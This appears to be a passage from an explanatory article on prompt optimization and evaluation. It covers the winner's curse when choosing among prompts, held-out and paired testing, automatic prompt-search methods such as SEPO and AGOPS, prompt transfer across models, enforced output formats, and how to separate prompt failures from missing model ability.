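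Prompt search helps Flash Lite more than Muse Spark, but Flash Lite's new lead of about one point is weak evidence that it is the better model. Each score varied by about a point between runs, and the comparison uses the method that did best on the test puzzles.

### Why the winning prompt looks too good

Suppose the shop's staff write twenty versions of the guideline and try each on the same fifty customer questions. All twenty are equally good, but the staff don't know that. With every version, the model always handles 25 of the questions correctly, always fails 5, and has an even chance on each of the other 20, so the true success rate is 70%.

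A typical version gets 10 of the 20 uncertain questions right, but the luckiest of twenty versions will get about 14 right on average, for a total of 39 out of 50. The staff would announce that this prompt works 78% of the time, but its success rate in later use would be 70%. If all 50 questions had been uncertain, each with a 70% chance of success, the winner would have scored about 82%.

Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for its average size:

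overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance due to real differences between prompts, and κ depends on the number of prompts (about 1.87 for twenty). In the shop's case, h² is 0 and σ is about 4.5 points, which gives 8 points. Real differences reduce the problem but don't remove it. If they were as large as the noise, σ would be 6.3 points and h² would be 0.5, so the winner would look 12 points better than the average prompt but actually be 6 points better.

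Accepting only edits that seem to help doesn't prevent this. Suppose an edit really lowers the score by 3 points, and the measurement has a standard error of 3 points. The edit will look like an improvement about one time in six, and when it does, it will appear to gain 1.6 points on average. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomized experiments in general, found the bias largest when samples are small and the candidates are nearly tied. Both conditions usually hold when people test small wording changes on fifty questions.

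The remedy is a *held-out test set*, a second set of questions not used to write or choose the prompt. The winning prompt's luck on the first fifty questions doesn't carry over, so its expected score on the new ones is 70%. The staff may look at this score only once. If they then try another prompt and keep whichever does better, they have used the held-out set to choose the prompt.

A held-out set removes the bias but not the noise. A *paired comparison* removes some of the noise by running the old and new prompts on the same held-out questions and counting those whose results changed. Hard questions then count against both prompts equally. In Mitra and Mahmud's IFBench test, which used held-out requests, the new prompt fixed 12 responses and broke 2. If the prompts were equally good, fixes and breaks would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of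 the time. For GPT-4o mini, the new prompt fixed 6 and broke 4, which is no evidence of improvement.

Comparing paired results also shows changes that aren't visible in the total. On a legal task that involved deciding whether a statement counts as hearsay, GPT-4o mini's score fell by one item out of 49, but 8 answers were newly right and 9 were newly wrong. Some such changes happen even when the prompt stays the same. When the researchers reran a prompt on the 42 IFBench requests, one result changed.

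Real searches lose part of their apparent gains on new items. Mitra and Mahmud's 17 runs that ended with an edited prompt gained an average of 7.9 points on the items used to choose the prompt and 5.2 points on held-out ones. The worst case was again hearsay, where GPT-4.1 mini rose from 76% to 96% on the items used to choose the prompt but only from 71.4% to 73.5% on the held-out ones. In a separate check, a search run without the test items reached 73.4% on them, compared with 95.3% when the researchers supplied those same items as feedback.

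A gain can also reverse on new questions. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes a search that gained 15.6 points on the questions used for selection and lost 3.2 on held-out ones. But in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a prompt chosen on only 24 tasks improved the agent's score by 0.079 on 500 others, none of which shared a topic with anything used in the search.

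### How an automatic search works

Most automatic searches repeat four steps: propose a prompt, score it on examples with known answers, work out what caused the errors, and edit. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEPO*, a method from August 2026, make each edit small enough to trace. The prompt is an outline of numbered steps with rules under each. It starts with three general steps (understand the problem, reason, give the answer) and no rules. Each round goes as follows:

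1. The program picks one of the prompts it has kept so far.
2. It collects up to six training examples: two that the prompt's last edit broke, one that the edit fixed, and three others.
3. A large model, Qwen3.5 397B, reads them and names the step that is to blame, with a reason.
4. The same model, in a second call, rewrites that part of the prompt.
5. The small model that will use the prompt tries it on the three other examples. If it doesn't get more of them right than before, the program drops the edit.
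6. Otherwise it tries all the training examples. The program keeps the new prompt if it scores higher than the old one, is shorter, or solves an example that no other kept prompt solves.

One run shows why it helps to record which examples an edit broke. The task was to sort words alphabetically, and the search had added a rule telling Llama 3.1 8B to compare its sorted list with the original. The model then repeated "anaheim" hundreds of times on one example and declared a wrongly sorted list correct on another. The next edit removed the rule and told the model not to go over the list again. The search had discovered without help that asking a small model to check itself can do harm, as Ferraz and colleagues also found.

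Across 14 tasks in reasoning, coding and exam knowledge, average accuracy on held-out items rose from 49.1% to 61.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 57.1% to 73.3% for Qwen3 8B. GEPA, an earlier search method given the same budget for testing prompts, reached 58.8% and 71.1%. A run with Llama used 2.9 million tokens and cost about $0.17. The 50 to 200 training examples with known answers, plus a held-out set, would probably cost the shop far more.

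The starting prompt makes some of these gains larger than a user would see. It told the model to finish with "Answer: (X)", a format that suits multiple-choice questions, and Llama scored 0% on word sorting. The final prompt, which specified how to write out the list, raised the score to 58.2%. Part of the gain probably came from telling the model the format the scoring program accepted. In the pilot for *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, two search methods started from a hand-tuned prompt instead. One ran for almost ten hours and returned the original prompt, and the other rejected all 20 edits it tried.

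### When the prompt leaves something out

Rewording can't supply a fact that the prompt doesn't contain. Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, a July 2026 paper, therefore search for advice to the people who write prompts. Their method, AGOPS, tests each piece of advice on simulated users:

1. A writer model receives the advice, an incomplete question and the reference answer, and writes a fuller prompt.
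2. A program rejects prompts that copy too much of the answer.
3. A solver model sees only the new prompt and answers it.
4. Another model reads the scores and errors and revises the advice.

The team used questions with essential details removed, such as "How many boys are in the third class?" with no class sizes given. The table shows the share of held-out questions GPT-4.1 mini answered correctly.

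| Subject | Incomplete question (%) | After ordinary prompt search with GEPA (%) | Rewritten without advice (%) | Rewritten with AGOPS advice (%) | Complete question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 1.1 | 1.2 | 8.9 | 90.6 | 96.4 |
| Mathematics exams | 24.8 | 42.6 | 54.6 | 89.1 | 94.1 |
| Medicine | 87.7 | 87.9 | 74.9 | 90.4 | 98.6 |
| Programming | 33.9 | 34.1 | 49.7 | 87.6 | 77.0 |

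The last column shows that GPT-4.1 mini could do the arithmetic. It declined to answer the incomplete questions 94.6% of the time, which is sensible but counts as a failure. Ordinary prompt search cut refusals to 15.8% but left accuracy almost unchanged, so its main effect was to make the model guess.

Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the fourth column of results is an upper limit, because the writer model had seen the reference answer and a real user hasn't. The results may be too high even for an upper limit. In programming, the rewritten prompts beat the complete questions by more than ten points. The team says this is because those "complete" questions also lack details, but its printed advice to the writer model is to describe the exact logic of the reference solution, which comes close to giving the answer.

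A more realistic test put the advice in the solver's system prompt as a checklist of what to ask the user, though another model still simulated the user. With up to ten rounds of questions, the checklist raised scores by about 33 points in programming and 14 in arithmetic.

### Do the prompts work on other models?

Neither Ma and colleagues nor Richter and colleagues tested the text they found for one model on another. AGOPS did produce different advice for different models. For arithmetic, its advice was to ask GPT-4.1 mini for brief step-by-step reasoning but to ask Qwen3 32B for only the final number.

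Lesort and colleagues tested whether prompts transfer between models by trying the best prompt from each of seven models on the others. Of the 49 combinations, 31 did better than the plain instruction, 16 did worse and two did the same. Flash Lite's prompt, which had helped its own model most, harmed five of the seven others. The prompt for Jev 1.13, one of the weakest models, helped all seven and raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, more than any search run on DeepSeek itself had achieved.

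Some losses are much larger. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a grammar-correction prompt tuned for Gemini cut Qwen3 8B's score from 50.7 to 23.6, while one tuned for Qwen raised it slightly, to 52.3. If the shop changes models, it should therefore retest its guideline, including the parts tuned for the old model.

### Forcing the output into the right form

A model can also fail a test because it ignores an instruction about how to answer, and such a failure is weak evidence about the ability the test is meant to measure. In a June 2026 study of frontier models answering without written reasoning, some models kept reasoning despite the instruction, so their scores did not measure what the researchers wanted to know. The researchers used enforced output formats to re-run the combinations in which non-compliance exceeded 5%.

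Software usually enforces a format by blocking any next token that would break it. If only the letters A to D are allowed, the model cannot write an explanation first. In the June study, the effect of enforcement on scores varied. One would expect this if enforcement removes reasoning that had been helping some models but also puts previously unreadable answers into a form the scoring program can read.

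The chess results show that an answer in the correct form can still be wrong. Jev 1.13 picks from a list of legal moves instead of writing text, so it never makes an illegal move, but it solved only 7.3% of the puzzles. Muse Spark solved 31.9%, even though 9.0% of its moves were illegal or unreadable. Similarly, enforcing a format could guarantee the shop valid JSON, but it could not ensure that a paraphrase keeps the request for a refund.

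A restricted format can also make a model look less able than it is. With the plain instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro used about a dozen tokens per chess move, barely more than the move itself, and solved 11.6% and 14.5% of the puzzles. Gemini 3.5 Flash used 944 tokens per move and solved 55.4%. No search method produced a significant gain for Haiku, but that is weak evidence about how well it would play if it reasoned at length first.

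### What would show that the ability is missing

Each further test rules out another explanation for a failure.

If the model fails under many wordings by different people, including a plain one, a badly chosen phrase probably isn't the cause. If it also fails with worked examples in the prompt, it probably isn't misunderstanding the words. If it still fails after someone points out the broken rule, it didn't just overlook the rule. The Mistral 7B replies that still broke rules after feedback in Ferraz and colleagues' experiment are therefore much better evidence of a limit in the model than the first failures.

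Failure after fine-tuning is the hardest kind to blame on the prompt. If a model still fails after training on many correct examples of the same task, it probably either lacks the ability or was trained badly. Success is harder to interpret, because the training may have taught the model something new. For example, Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on checkable rules and showed that it could learn to follow rules about words, but not that it could have done so before.

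Repeated attempts can also help show whether the prompt or the model is at fault. On a set of difficult questions that require combining facts from several passages, Llama 3.1 8B was right 8.0% of the time with Ma and colleagues' starting prompt. In 64 attempts per question, it answered 31.0% of them correctly at least once. With the prompt that SEPO found, it got 29.3% right in a single attempt. The better prompt seems mainly to have made the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. The model failed the other 69.0% of questions in all 64 attempts, but every attempt used the same prompt, so these failures are only partial evidence of a missing ability.

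The pattern of failures can help show whether the prompt or the model is at fault. With SEPO's final prompt, Llama correctly sorted 79% of lists of up to five words but only 31% of lists of 16 or more. Accuracy fell with length under every version of the prompt the researchers examined. An unclear instruction would not normally become less clear as the list gets longer, so this looks like a limit on how much sorting the model can do in one pass. It could sort a long list if it were allowed to write and run a short program.

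### Is a user's ordinary prompt the fair test?

Some people would object that none of this matters to customers, because hardly anyone who uses a chat model has labelled examples, a search program and a held-out set. If a model follows a guideline only after 2,000 trial runs, that ability doesn't help them. A ranking based on tuned prompts also partly measures the tuning. On this view, a fair test would use the prompts an ordinary person would type.

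This is the right way to test a product. It also favours the average result over the best one, and it needs a sample of real prompts, because a single "ordinary" prompt chosen by a researcher could happen to work unusually well or badly. But it is a poor way to test ability. GPT-4.1 mini's score of 1.1% on incomplete arithmetic questions accurately describes what users would get from those questions, but it doesn't show that the model can't do arithmetic.

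The shop writes its guideline once and uses it thousands of times, so it is worth trying many wordings and judging the result by the winning prompt's score on held-out questions. If each employee types their own instructions instead, the average score over their prompts is a better measure. A model that scores 75% with everyone's wording may then be better for the shop than one that scores 85% with the best wording and 60% with most others.
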